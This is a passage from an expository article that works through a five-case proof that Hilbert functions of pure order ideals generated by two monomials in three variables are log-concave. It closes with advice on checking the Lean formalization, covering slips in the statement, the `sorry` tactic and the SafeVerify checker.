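The numerator expands into eight terms. Dividing it by 1 − q takes running sums of its coefficients, so a term q^k contributes 1 in every degree from k onwards. The second difference therefore starts at 1. It drops by 1 at each of the degrees α + 1, β + 1 and γ + 1, rises by 1 at each of α + β + 2, α + γ + 2 and β + γ + 2, and finally drops by 1 at α + β + γ + 3. If two of these degrees coincide, their effects add.

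For xy²z², the numerator is (1 − q²)(1 − q³)² = 1 − q² − 2q³ + 2q⁵ + q⁶ − q⁸. Its running sums are 1, 1, 0, −2, −2, 0, 1, 1, 0, which are the second differences of 1, 3, 5, 5, 3, 1 followed by zeros.

Tsoukalas and colleagues record the same function as a formula. Write 1{…} for the number that is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Then the box of m = (α, β, γ) satisfies

Δ²h_m(t) = 1{t ≤ α} + 1{t ≤ β} + 1{t ≤ γ}
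− 1{t ≤ α + β + 1} − 1{t ≤ α + γ + 1} − 1{t ≤ β + γ + 1}
+ 1{t ≤ α + β + γ + 2}.

To get this from the running sums, we replace each "1 from degree k onwards" with 1 − 1{t ≤ k − 1}. The constants cancel because 1 − 3 + 3 − 1 = 0.

Their own derivation counts divisors directly. Multiplying a divisor of m of degree t − 1 by z gives a divisor of degree t, unless it already contains z^γ. The divisors of degree t that do not arise this way are those that contain no z. So Δh_m(t) is the number of divisors of x^α y^β of degree t, minus the number of degree t − γ − 1. For xy²z² in degree 3, the divisors of xy² have the counts 1, 2, 2, 1 in degrees 0 to 3, so the first difference is 1 − 1 = 0, which matches the step from 5 to 5. The counts for x^α y^β rise by 1 at each step, then stay level, then fall by 1 at each step, so taking one more difference gives the formula above.

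### Where the second difference is positive

The formula has three positive terms for single exponents, three negative terms for pairs and one positive term for the whole degree. We can bound the total from above by counting how many of the exponents are at least t.

- If all three are, then every condition in the formula holds and the total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.
- If exactly two are, then each pair contains one of them, so all three pair conditions hold. The total is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0.
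- If exactly one is, then the two pairs that contain it satisfy their conditions. The total is at most 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.
- If none is, the only positive term left is the last one. The total is 1 if that condition holds and all pair conditions fail, and otherwise it is at most 0.

So the second difference of a box never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 in exactly two ranges of degrees t. In the lower range, t is no larger than the smallest exponent. In the upper range, t is at least α + β + 2, α + γ + 2 and β + γ + 2, and at most |m| + 2, where |m| = α + β + γ is the degree of the monomial.

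When t is no larger than any exponent, the box contains every monomial of degree t in three variables, so all of them are divisors. Their number is the triangular number (t + 1)(t + 2)/2. The triangular numbers 1, 3, 6, 10, … rise by 2, 3, 4, …, so their second difference is 1.

The upper range mirrors the lower one. Replacing a divisor u by m/u turns degree t into degree |m| − t, so the counts are symmetric and end in the triangular numbers …, 10, 6, 3, 1. The differences between these are −4, −3 and −2, which increase by 1 each time, so the second difference is again 1. The range extends two degrees past |m| because the counts there are 0, which makes the next two differences −1 and 0 and continues the pattern.

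The upper range starts at the largest pair sum plus 2. The counts end in degree |m|, which is the largest pair sum plus the smallest exponent. The upper range therefore starts by degree |m| only if every exponent is at least 2. The box of x²y²z² has the counts 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1, and its upper range starts at 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, the last of these degrees, where the drop shrinks from 3 to 2. In the box of xy²z², the smallest exponent is 1, so the counts end in degree 5, one degree before the upper range starts.

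Coll used the same expansion in 2026 on a different sum, in which the list for a box with sides p, r and s is shifted up by one degree and added to a row of p + r + s ones. For sides 2, 2 and 2, the lists 0, 1, 3, 3, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 add up to 1, 2, 4, 4, 2, 1. Such a list is symmetric, so only the first half needs checking, and there the log-concavity inequality could fail only in the lower range. In that range the entries are triangular numbers plus 1, and Coll computes the surplus in the inequality as (j − 1)(j + 2)/2 in degree j. The list H for two monomials is not symmetric, so the proof of the 2026 theorem must also cover the upper range.

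### The two inequalities left to prove

Shifting a list does not create larger second differences. Below degree c all entries of g are zero, and from degree c onwards Δ²g(t) is the second difference of the box of M_red at t − c. So Δ²f and Δ²g are both at most 1, and Δ²H is at most 2. In the running example the values are:

| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
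| Δ²f(t) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Δ²g(t) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Δ²H(t) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The bound of 2 depends on the split. We could also compute H by adding the full boxes of m₁ and m₂ and subtracting the box of their common divisors. But the second difference of a box is at most 1 and can be as low as −2, so this method would give only the bound 1 + 1 − (−2) = 4.

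Log-concavity concerns the degrees d with 0 < d < e. Where Δ²H(d+1) is at most 0, the identity already settles the matter. Since all counts are whole numbers, the only other possible values are 1 and 2, and the identity turns the theorem into two statements:

- if Δ²H(d+1) = 1, then H(d−1) ≤ (ΔH(d))²;
- if Δ²H(d+1) = 2, then 2 · H(d−1) ≤ (ΔH(d))².

In the running example, the value 2 occurs only in degrees 6 and 7, beyond the socle degree 5, so the second inequality never comes into play. A larger pair shows both at work. For x²y³z⁴ and x⁵y²z², of degree 9, the split has c = 3 and M_red = (2, 2, 2):

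| Degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| ΔH | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 | −4 | −6 | −4 |
| Δ²H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −3 | −2 | 2 |

At the end of the list, H falls by 6 and then by 4, so Δ²H(9) = 2. For d = 8, the second inequality requires 2 × 12 = 24 to be at most 6² = 36, which is true. The first inequality applies near the beginning, where, for instance, d = 2 gives Δ²H(3) = 1 and requires 3 ≤ 3².

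Where H is decreasing, the inequalities require the current drop, H(d−1) − H(d), to be at least the square root of H(d−1) if the next drop is smaller by 1, and at least the square root of 2 · H(d−1) if the next drop is smaller by 2.

With two monomials, the value is 2 only if both boxes have second difference 1 in degree d + 1. Their counts near that degree are then triangular numbers, and the inequality becomes a calculation with explicit formulas. The value is 1 only if one box has second difference 1 and the other has 0. Triangular numbers then describe only the box with second difference 1, and the difficulty is to bound the other box's contribution.

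## Second half of the proof: the five cases

It remains to prove, for 0 < d < e, that H(d−1) ≤ (ΔH(d))² when Δ²H(d+1) = 1, and that 2 · H(d−1) ≤ (ΔH(d))² when Δ²H(d+1) = 2. Tsoukalas and colleagues split the proof into five cases, according to which box has second difference 1 in degree d + 1 and whether that degree is in the box's lower or upper range.

In every case, the right side minus the left side equals H(d)² − H(d−1) · H(d+1), by the identity from the first half of the proof. We call this number the surplus; it is the margin by which log-concavity holds in degree d, so we can check each case directly against the list.

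### Formulas for a single box

Let m be a monomial of degree n. In the lower range, where t is no larger than any exponent of m, the counts are the triangular numbers:

2h_m(t) = (t + 1)(t + 2) and Δh_m(t) = t + 1.

The other formulas come from the symmetry of the box, which pairs the divisors of degree t with those of degree n − t. The sum of two exponents is n minus the third, so t is at least every such pair sum exactly when n − t is at most every exponent. In that case the box contains every monomial of degree n − t, and

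2h_m(t) = (n − t + 1)(n − t + 2).

If t − 1 is also at least every pair sum, subtracting the two counts gives

Δh_m(t) = −(n − t + 2).

Both formulas still hold in degrees n + 1 and n + 2, where the counts are zero. The upper range begins two degrees after the largest pair sum. So if d + 1 is in the upper range of a box, we know the box's count exactly in degrees d − 1, d and d + 1, the three degrees in the log-concavity inequality.

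Outside these ranges the proof uses two weaker facts. One is an upper bound that holds in every degree:

2h_m(t) ≤ (n − t + 1)(n − t + 2).

For t ≤ n, the left side is twice the number of divisors of degree n − t, and the right side is twice the number of all monomials of that degree. For t > n, the left side is zero and the right side is nonnegative.

The other fact is that a box's counts do not rise past their midpoint:

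if 2t ≥ n + 1, then Δh_m(t) ≤ 0.

Zanello proved that the counts for one monomial are log-concave, so they never rise after a fall. Suppose they rose from degree t − 1 to degree t with 2t > n + 1. By symmetry, they would fall from degree n − t to degree n − t + 1. Since n − t + 1 ≤ t − 1, the rise would come after the fall, a contradiction. If 2t = n + 1, then t − 1 = n − t, so the two counts are equal by symmetry.

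For example, the box of x²y²z² has the counts 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. The lower formula gives 1, 3, 6 in degrees 0 to 2, and the mirrored formula gives 6, 3, 1 in degrees 4 to 6. Neither formula applies in degree 3, where the upper bound is 4 × 5 / 2 = 10 and the count is 7 because x³, y³ and z³ are not divisors of x²y²z².

The doctoral thesis *Contribution in combinatorics in commutative algebra* (2007) already gives the full list of such formulas for algebras defined by three equations of the same degree k, which have the same Hilbert function as the box with all exponents equal to k − 1. In degree k − 1 + j, up to the midpoint, the count is the triangular number minus 3j(j + 1)/2. The subtracted term counts the monomials in which one exponent is too large, j(j + 1)/2 for each variable. For k = 3 and j = 1, this term is 3, the number of monomials missing from the box of x²y²z² in degree 3.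 The 2026 proof doesn't need exact counts in the middle of a box.

### Why there are only five cases

The sequence H is f + g, where f is the count for the box of m₁ and g is the count for the box of M_red, shifted up in degree by c = m₁(x) + 1. We say that g is in its lower or upper range in degree t when the box of M_red is in that range in degree t − c.

Both lists end in degree e, because M_red has degree e − c. With ρ = e − d, the upper bound therefore takes the same form for both:

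2f(d) ≤ (ρ + 1)(ρ + 2) and 2g(d) ≤ (ρ + 1)(ρ + 2).

The second differences of f and g in degree d + 1 can only be 1 + 0, 0 + 1 or 1 + 1. A box with second difference 1 is in either its lower or its upper range, so there are two cases for 1 + 0, two for 0 + 1, and at first sight four for 1 + 1.

Three of those four are impossible. If Δ²g(d+1) = 1, then d + 1 is at least c, because g and its differences are zero before degree c. But if f were in its lower range, d + 1 would be at most m₁(x), which is c − 1. So f must be in its upper range, and

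d + 1 ≥ m₁(x) + m₁(y) + 2.

If g were in its lower range, then d + 1 − c would be at most the y-exponent of M_red. That exponent is m₂(y), which is at most m₁(y) because m₂ is larger than m₁ only in x. It would follow that

d + 1 ≤ c + m₁(y) = m₁(x) + m₁(y) + 1,

which contradicts the previous inequality. Both boxes are therefore in their upper ranges, and these five cases remain:

| Case | Δ²f(d+1) | Δ²g(d+1) | Range in degree d + 1 |
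|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 | f lower |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | f upper |
| B1 | 0 | 1 | g lower |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | g upper |
| C | 1 | 1 | f and g upper |

The pair x²y⁴z⁴ and x⁵y²z³, both of degree 10, illustrates three of the five cases. Here m₁ = (2, 4, 4), m₂ = (5, 2, 3), c = 3 and M_red = (2, 2, 3).

| Degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
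| f | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 17 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| ΔH | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | −3 | −5 | −6 | −4 |
| Δ²f | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Δ²g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

We find the case for degree d from the entries of the last two rows in degree d + 1. For d = 1 the entries are 1 and 0, and f is in its lower range, so this is case A1. For d = 2 and d = 3 they are 0 and 1, and g is in its lower range, so this is case B1. For d = 9 they are 1 and 1, which is case C. For d = 4 to 8 their sum is negative, and log-concavity follows from the identity alone.

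### Case A1: f in its lower range

In this case d + 1 ≤ m₁(x) < c, so g is still zero in every degree up to d + 1. The entries of H are those of f, and f is in its run of triangular numbers:

H(d−1) = d(d + 1)/2 and ΔH(d) = d + 1.

The surplus is

(d + 1)² − d(d + 1)/2 = (d + 1)(d + 2)/2.

This equals H(d), which is positive. In the example with d = 1, H(0) = 1 and ΔH(1) = 2, so the surplus is 4 − 1 = 3, which is H(1). Calculating the surplus directly from the list also gives 3² − 1 × 6 = 3.

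### Case A2: f in its upper range

Now f has second difference 1 near the end of the list and g has second difference 0. The formulas for the upper range give f exactly:

f(d−1) = (ρ + 2)(ρ + 3)/2 and Δf(d) = −(ρ + 2).

No such formula is available for g. The proof first shows that g is not rising. The upper range of f means that d + 1 is at least every pair sum plus 2, and in particular

d ≥ m₁(x) + m₁(y) + 1 and d ≥ m₁(x) + m₁(z) + 1.

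Either of these implies d ≥ c. Adding them, and using that the exponents of m₁ add up to e, gives

2d ≥ e + m₁(x) + 2 = e + c + 1.

Subtracting 2c from both sides gives 2(d − c) ≥ (e − c) + 1. Since M_red has degree e − c, d − c is past the midpoint of that box, so Δg(d) ≤ 0.

We also need an upper bound on g. The bound in degree d − 1, g(d−1) ≤ (ρ + 2)(ρ + 3)/2, is too weak because it gives only H(d−1) ≤ (ρ + 2)(ρ + 3), while Δg(d) ≤ 0 gives only (ΔH(d))² ≥ (ρ + 2)². The first bound exceeds the second by ρ + 2.

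The published proof avoids the loss by bounding g one degree later and stepping back. In degree d the bound is g(d) ≤ (ρ + 1)(ρ + 2)/2, and g(d−1) = g(d) − Δg(d), so

g(d−1) ≤ (ρ + 1)(ρ + 2)/2 − Δg(d).

Adding f(d−1) puts two consecutive triangular numbers together, and their sum is a square:

H(d−1) ≤ (ρ + 2)(ρ + 3)/2 + (ρ + 1)(ρ + 2)/2 − Δg(d) = (ρ + 2)² − Δg(d).

A steep fall in g makes this bound on H(d−1) larger, but it also makes ΔH(d) more negative, and that effect is stronger because ΔH(d) enters the inequality squared:

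(ΔH(d))² = (ρ + 2 − Δg(d))² = (ρ + 2)² − 2(ρ + 2)Δg(d) + (Δg(d))².

Subtracting the bound on H(d−1) leaves

Δg(d) · (Δg(d) − 2(ρ + 2) + 1).

Tsoukalas and colleagues double both sides of the inequality to avoid fractions, so the expression in their proof is

2Δg(d) · (Δg(d) − 2(ρ + 2) + 1).

The factor Δg(d) is zero or negative, and the bracket is negative because ρ is at least 1 when d < e. Their product is therefore zero or positive, which proves the case.

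For example, take x²y³z³ and x⁴y²z², both of degree 8. Here m₁ = (2, 3, 3), m₂ = (4, 2, 2), c = 3 and M_red = (1, 2, 2).

| Degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 2 |

The drops at the end of f are 3 and 2, so Δ²f(8) = 1. Those at the end of g are 2 and 2, so Δ²g(8) = 0. This puts d = 7 in case A2, with ρ = 1. As the formulas predict, f(6) = 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 and Δf(7) = −3. For g we have Δg(7) = −2, and the bound g(7) ≤ 2 × 3 / 2 = 3 is attained. The doubled expression is

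2 × (−2) × (−2 − 6 + 1) = 28,

which gives a surplus of 14. From the list, H(6) = 11 and ΔH(7) = −5, and 25 − 11 is also 14. The weaker bound would have failed here, because it allows H(6) to be as large as 12 and guarantees only 9 for the square.

### The shift reduction

For the two B cases, the proof moves the inequality up by one degree. Let D = d + 1 and suppose Δ²H(D) = 1. The first difference then grows by 1 from degree d to degree D, so ΔH(d) = ΔH(D) − 1. Going back two steps from H(D) gives

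H(d−1) = H(D) − ΔH(D) − ΔH(d) = H(D) − 2ΔH(D) + 1.

Squaring the expression for ΔH(d) produces the same two extra terms:

(ΔH(d))² = (ΔH(D))² − 2ΔH(D) + 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels them:

(ΔH(d))² − H(d−1) = (ΔH(D))² − H(D).

It is therefore enough to prove H(D) ≤ (ΔH(D))². Tsoukalas and colleagues state the reduction as a one-way implication, but the equation shows that the difference between the two sides is the same in both inequalities, so each implies the other.

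The reason is that log-concavity treats the two neighbours of H(d) alike. The original identity expresses H(d)² − H(d−1) · H(d+1) in terms of the left neighbour and the step up to the middle. Starting from the right neighbour instead gives

H(d)² − H(d−1) · H(d+1) = (ΔH(d+1))² − H(d+1) · Δ²H(d+1),

and with Δ²H(d+1) = 1 this is the shifted inequality. On the descent, the right neighbour is the smaller of the two, and the upper bound for a box is smaller there as well.

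In the last example, the surplus for d = 7 was 25 − 11 = 14. The values one degree later, H(8) = 2 and ΔH(8) = −4, give the same number, 16 − 2 = 14.

### Case B1: g in its lower range

Here D is at least c and D − c is no larger than any exponent of M_red, so g is in its initial run of triangular numbers:

g(D) = (D − c + 1)(D − c + 2)/2 and Δg(D) = D − c + 1.

We now use the condition Δ²f(D) = 0 to get information about f, going through the formula for the second difference of a box term by term. The whole degree contributes 1 because D is at most e + 2.

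The x-exponent contributes nothing, because D ≥ c > m₁(x). Both pairs that include x contribute −1, since

D ≤ c + m₂(y) ≤ m₁(x) + m₁(y) + 1,

and the same holds with z in place of y. These two pairs and the whole degree add up to −1. What remains is the contribution of y, of z and of the pair y, z. If D were larger than m₁(y) + m₁(z) + 1, none of those three would contribute and the second difference would be −1. So the pair contributes −1, the total so far is −2, and both y and z must contribute 1 to bring it to zero. Therefore

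D ≤ m₁(y) and D ≤ m₁(z).

With this, the first difference of f has a simple value. By the counting argument from the first half of the proof, Δf(D) is the number of monomials in y and z alone that divide m₁ and have degree D, minus the number that have degree D − c. Since D is no larger than either exponent, these numbers are D + 1 and D − c + 1, and

Δf(D) = (D + 1) − (D − c + 1) = c.

The published proof then bounds f(D). For every degree k from 1 to D, y and z still contribute 1 each, the three pairs contribute −3 and the whole degree contributes 1, so Δ²f(k) is at least 0. The first differences of f therefore never decrease up to degree D. Since f(D) is the sum of D + 1 of them and the last is c,

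f(D) ≤ (D + 1)c.

Write n for D − c + 1, which is at least 1, so that D + 1 = c + n. The doubled inequality to prove is 2H(D) ≤ 2(ΔH(D))². Its left side is at most 2c(c + n) + n(n + 1), and its right side is 2(c + n)². The difference is

2(c + n)² − 2c(c + n) − n(n + 1) = 2cn + n(n − 1) ≥ 0.

This proves the inequality in degree D, and the shift reduction carries it back to degree d.

For d = 3 in the first example, D = 4, c = 3 and n = 2. The table gives f(4) = 12, Δf(4) = 3, g(4) = 3 and Δg(4) = 2. So H(4) = 15 and ΔH(4) = 5, and the surplus is 25 − 15 = 10. In degree d it is also 4² − 6 = 10. The estimate gives a lower bound of only (2 × 3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/2 = 7, because it allows f(4) to be as large as 15. For d = 2, the surplus is 4² − 10 = 6 and the lower bound is 3.

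We can remove this slack by counting f(D) exactly. The exponent of x in a divisor of m₁ can be any i from 0 to c − 1, and each choice leaves D − i + 1 ways to divide the remaining degree between y and z. Adding these up gives

f(D) = c(c + 1)/2 + cn.

*Generic initial ideal for complete intersections of embedding dimension three* has the same formula for boxes in which one side is long compared with the other two, as part of a complete list of their counts. With g(D) = n(n + 1)/2, the sum is

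H(D) = (c + n)(c + n + 1)/2 = (D + 1)(D + 2)/2,

which is the number of all monomials of degree D in three variables.

The order ideal therefore contains every monomial of degree D, which we can also check directly. If a monomial of degree D has x-exponent below c, it divides m₁, because its other exponents are at most D and hence at most m₁(y) and m₁(z). If its x-exponent is c or more, its y- and z-exponents add up to at most D − c, so it divides m₂. An order ideal that contains every monomial of degree D also contains every monomial of lower degree. So the values of H up to degree D are triangular numbers, and the calculation from case A1 proves case B1 without the bound on f or the shift. Its surplus formula gives H(3) = 10 for d = 3 and H(2) = 6 for d = 2, which match the table.

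### Case B2: g in its upper range

This case is the counterpart of A2, with g known exactly and f only bounded. After the shift, the relevant distance from the end of the list is σ = e − D. (Tsoukalas and colleagues use the letter ρ for this number too, although it is one less than e − d.) The upper formulas give

g(D) = (σ + 1)(σ + 2)/2 and Δg(D) = −(σ + 2),

and the upper bound for f is

f(D) ≤ (σ + 1)(σ + 2)/2.

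To see that f is not rising, we use the fact that D − c is at least every pair sum of M_red plus 2. Each exponent appears in two of the three pairs, so adding the three inequalities gives 3(D − c) ≥ 2(e − c) + 6. This implies 2(D − c) > (e − c) + 1, and adding 2c to both sides gives

2D > e + c + 1 > e + 1.

So D is past the midpoint of the box of m₁, and Δf(D) ≤ 0.

The two bounds now give

H(D) ≤ (σ + 1)(σ + 2) and (ΔH(D))² = (σ + 2 − Δf(D))² ≥ (σ + 2)².

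Since (σ + 2)² exceeds (σ + 1)(σ + 2) by σ + 2, the surplus is at least σ + 2. The degree D is at most e, so σ is at least 0 and the surplus is at least 2. The shift reduction then proves the original inequality.

For example, the pair xy³z⁴ and x⁴y²z², also of degree 8, has m₁ = (1, 3, 4), m₂ = (4, 2, 2), c = 2 and M_red = (2, 2, 2).

| Degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
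| f | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 2 |

In the last two steps, f drops by 2 each time, while g drops by 3 and then by 2, so d = 7 belongs to case B2 with D = 8 and σ = 0. The formulas give g(8) = 1 and Δg(8) = −2, and the table gives f(8) = 1 and Δf(8) = −2. The shifted inequality holds because H(8) = 2 is 14 less than (−4)² = 16. The unshifted inequality holds by the same margin, since 11 is 14 less than 25.

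The last three entries of H are 11, 6, 2, as in the example for case A2, but there f ended in 6, 3, 1 and g in 5, 3, 1, while here f ends in 5, 3, 1 and g in 6, 3, 1. The two cases are also the same in general, because the final estimate for B2 uses only that one box is in its upper range and the other is past its midpoint, in either order. In case A2 the box of M_red is already past its midpoint in degree d, and so also in degree d + 1. If we apply the shift reduction there too, we can use the short estimate from B2 instead of the longer algebra involving Δg(d).

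### Case C: both boxes in their upper ranges

This is the only case in which the second difference of H is 2, so the inequality to prove is 2 · H(d−1) ≤ (ΔH(d))². With ρ = e − d again, the upper formulas apply to both boxes and give the same values for each:

f(d−1) = g(d−1) = (ρ + 2)(ρ + 3)/2 and Δf(d) = Δg(d) = −(ρ + 2).

Adding the boxes gives

H(d−1) = (ρ + 2)(ρ + 3) and ΔH(d) = −2(ρ + 2).

The surplus is

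4(ρ + 2)² − 2(ρ + 2)(ρ + 3) = 2(ρ + 2)(ρ + 1),

which is positive.

In the first example, d = 9 and ρ = 1. Twice H(8) is 24, the square of ΔH(9) = −6 is 36, and their difference is 12, which agrees with 2 × 3 × 2. This case is easy because f and g both end in 6, 3, 1 in the table, so H ends in 12, 6, 2, which is twice a log-concave list. Multiplying every entry by the same number does not affect log-concavity.

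The surplus is positive in all five cases, and by the identity it is also positive when Δ²H(d+1) is negative. So the theorem's inequality, H(d)² ≥ H(d−1) · H(d+1), is strict unless Δ²H(d+1) and ΔH(d) are both zero, which means that the three entries are equal. Equality occurs, for example, in the sequence 1, 3, 3, 3, 2 given by the monomials xz³ and yz³, where both sides are 9 in degree 2.

### Where the difficulty lies

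Cases A1 and C are routine because both boxes have explicit counts there. B1 is the longest case in the published proof, mostly because it has to establish Δf(D) = c and the bound on f(D). But it is no harder than A1, since H is still in its initial run of triangular numbers. The published proof also contains some unnecessary steps. It keeps the term 2Δf(D)(Δf(D) − c) through the final calculation of B1, although Δf(D) = c makes it zero, and in A2 it allows for d < c, which cannot occur.

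The estimates in A2 and B2 need more care because one of the boxes can have many shapes, which no single formula covers. The proof needs only that this box's count is at most a triangular number and is no longer rising. In degree d, the simplest bounds from these facts miss the target by ρ + 2, but in degree d + 1 they meet it with at least ρ + 1 to spare. The shift reduction takes two lines of algebra and is the most useful idea in this half of the proof.

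Tsoukalas and colleagues call the argument "substantial", citing its reformulation of the Hilbert function and its detailed case analysis. The reformulation seems more important. Once we know that H is a sum of two boxes ending in the same degree, and that neither has a second difference above 1, the cases need little more than triangular numbers and the symmetry of a box. Both the split and the algebra of differences had been published by 2022. The hard part was probably seeing that together they were enough, which is much easier to recognise with the finished proof at hand.

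## How to check the answer by hand, by computer and in Lean

AlphaProof Nexus wrote its proof in Lean, a language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file. A reader who knows the mathematics has to check that this statement correctly expresses Zanello's question, because a computer can only compare one formal statement with another. The theorem is elementary enough that a reader can also test it with a short program and go through the proof on paper.

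### Reading the formal statement

Tsoukalas and colleagues published the Lean proof on GitHub, in the repository google-deepmind/alphaproof-nexus-results, under APNOutputs/AICollaborator/AlgebraicGeometry. Their link leads to this folder, not a single file. The team solved two open problems in algebraic geometry, so a reader may have to identify the right theorem by its content.

The paper also defines the theorem's terms in a paragraph of prose. The definitions discussed here come from that paragraph and not from the Lean code, which needs the same reading, since nothing forces the two to agree. In Lean, the paragraph's definitions could look like this (the names and layout are only an illustration):

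```lean
import Mathlib

def totalDeg (m : Fin 3 → ℕ) : ℕ := m 0 + m 1 + m 2

def MaxIn (Γ : Finset (Fin 3 → ℕ)) (m : Fin 3 → ℕ) : Prop :=
  m ∈ Γ ∧ ∀ n ∈ Γ, m ≤ n → n ≤ m

def hcount (Γ : Finset (Fin 3 → ℕ)) (d : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  (Γ.filter (fun m => totalDeg m = d)).card

theorem type_two (Γ : Finset (Fin 3 → ℕ))
    (m₁ m₂ : Fin 3 → ℕ) (e i : ℕ)
    (closed : ∀ n ∈ Γ, ∀ m, m ≤ n → m ∈ Γ)
    (two : m₁ ≠ m₂ ∧ ∀ m, MaxIn Γ m ↔ m = m₁ ∨ m = m₂)
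    (same : totalDeg m₁ = e ∧ totalDeg m₂ = e)
    (hi : 0 < i ∧ i < e) :
    hcount Γ (i - 1) * hcount Γ (i + 1) ≤ hcount Γ i ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

A function of type `Fin 3 → ℕ` assigns a natural number to each of the positions 0, 1 and 2, so it is an exponent vector. The sign ≤ compares two such vectors coordinate by coordinate. `MaxIn` defines a maximal monomial as a member m of Γ such that every member above m is also below m, and so equals m. `hcount` counts the members of Γ in one degree.

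The named lines in the theorem are its hypotheses. `closed` makes Γ an order ideal, `two` gives it exactly two maximal monomials, `same` makes it pure, and `hi` restricts i to the inner degrees. The last line before the proof is the log-concavity inequality.

This matches the older definitions. Boij and colleagues define the type in the same way. Zanello starts from t monomials of degree e and counts their divisors, which gives the same result because different monomials of equal degree cannot divide each other, so all t are maximal. Zanello's example, xyz and xz², gives 1, 3, 4, 2 under either definition.

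For Zanello, codimension 3 means that the entry in degree 1 is 3, so all three variables must occur. The terminology paragraph requires only that three variables are available. The formal theorem therefore answers the question and also covers pairs such as x³y and xy³, whose list is 1, 2, 3, 4, 2. Two different monomials of the same degree need at least two variables between them, so the only extra cases have codimension 2, which Iarrobino had already settled.

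### Slips that Lean would not notice

The dangerous mistakes are those that make the statement too weak, because it can then be proved without establishing the intended theorem. A mistake that makes the statement too strong is usually noticed, because a false statement has no proof.

| Slip in the statement | Consequence | Does a proof exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 0 counts as an inner degree | The inequality would require 3 ≤ 1 | No |
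| The two degrees may differ | x⁴ and yz are a counterexample, with the list 1, 3, 2, 1, 1 | No |
| A single maximal monomial is also allowed | The theorem also covers single boxes | Yes, and it still answers the question |
| The type counts all members of Γ | Only {1, x}, {1, y} and {1, z} qualify, and they have no inner degree | Yes, but it is worthless |
| Γ is closed upwards instead of downwards | Only the empty set is finite and closed upwards, and it has no maximal monomials | Yes, but it is worthless |

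The first slip comes from Lean's subtraction of natural numbers, which stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. For i = 0 the inequality would become h(0) · h(1) ≤ h(0)², which is 3 ≤ 1 in codimension 3. The condition 0 < i excludes this case. No similar condition is needed for i = e, because h(e + 1) = 0 makes the left side zero.

The same quirk matters in the proof, because the differences are negative when the sequence decreases. With natural numbers, the step from 8 to 6 in the running example would be 0 instead of −2. Tsoukalas and colleagues avoid this by letting the sequences take integer values.

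A good way to catch the last two slips is to prove a test lemma, a small fact about a known example that should hold if the definitions are right. For instance, the lemma could state that the order ideal of xyz and xz² meets all the hypotheses and has the counts 1, 3, 4, 2. Either slip would make this lemma false. In another part of the project, on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), Tsoukalas and colleagues required the agent to prove test lemmas about the first few terms of each sequence before attempting the conjecture. They describe no such lemmas for the theorem on Hilbert functions, but a reader could add them in a few lines.

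### What Lean guarantees

In Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is an object of that type. People and AI systems usually build this object with tactics, which are commands that each carry out a step of reasoning. A small program called the kernel then checks the object against the basic rules of the logic. A faulty tactic or a language model's mistake can produce a bad proof, but the kernel will reject it unless the kernel has a bug.

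The tactic `sorry`, which ends the sample above, closes any goal without proving it, so a file can compile while parts of the proof are missing. Lean marks a theorem proved this way as depending on an axiom called `sorryAx`, and the command `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name shows whether it does. A finished proof normally uses at most three axioms: that equivalent propositions are equal, that related elements become equal in a quotient, and that one can choose an element from any nonempty type.

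Even if a Lean file compiles without `sorry`, the definitions and notation above the theorem need reading, because they can change what it means. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) gave a two-line file that redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is correct because 1 × 0 = 0. The file passes the standard checks, and Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

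*SafeVerify*, the checker that AlphaProof Nexus runs on every finished proof, deals with this by comparing two compiled files. The first is the target, which contains the definitions and the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The second contains the completed proof. The program works as follows:

1. It sends every declaration in both files through the kernel again.
2. For each declaration in the target, it looks for one in the second file with the same name, the same kind and the same type. A definition that was already complete must also have the same content.
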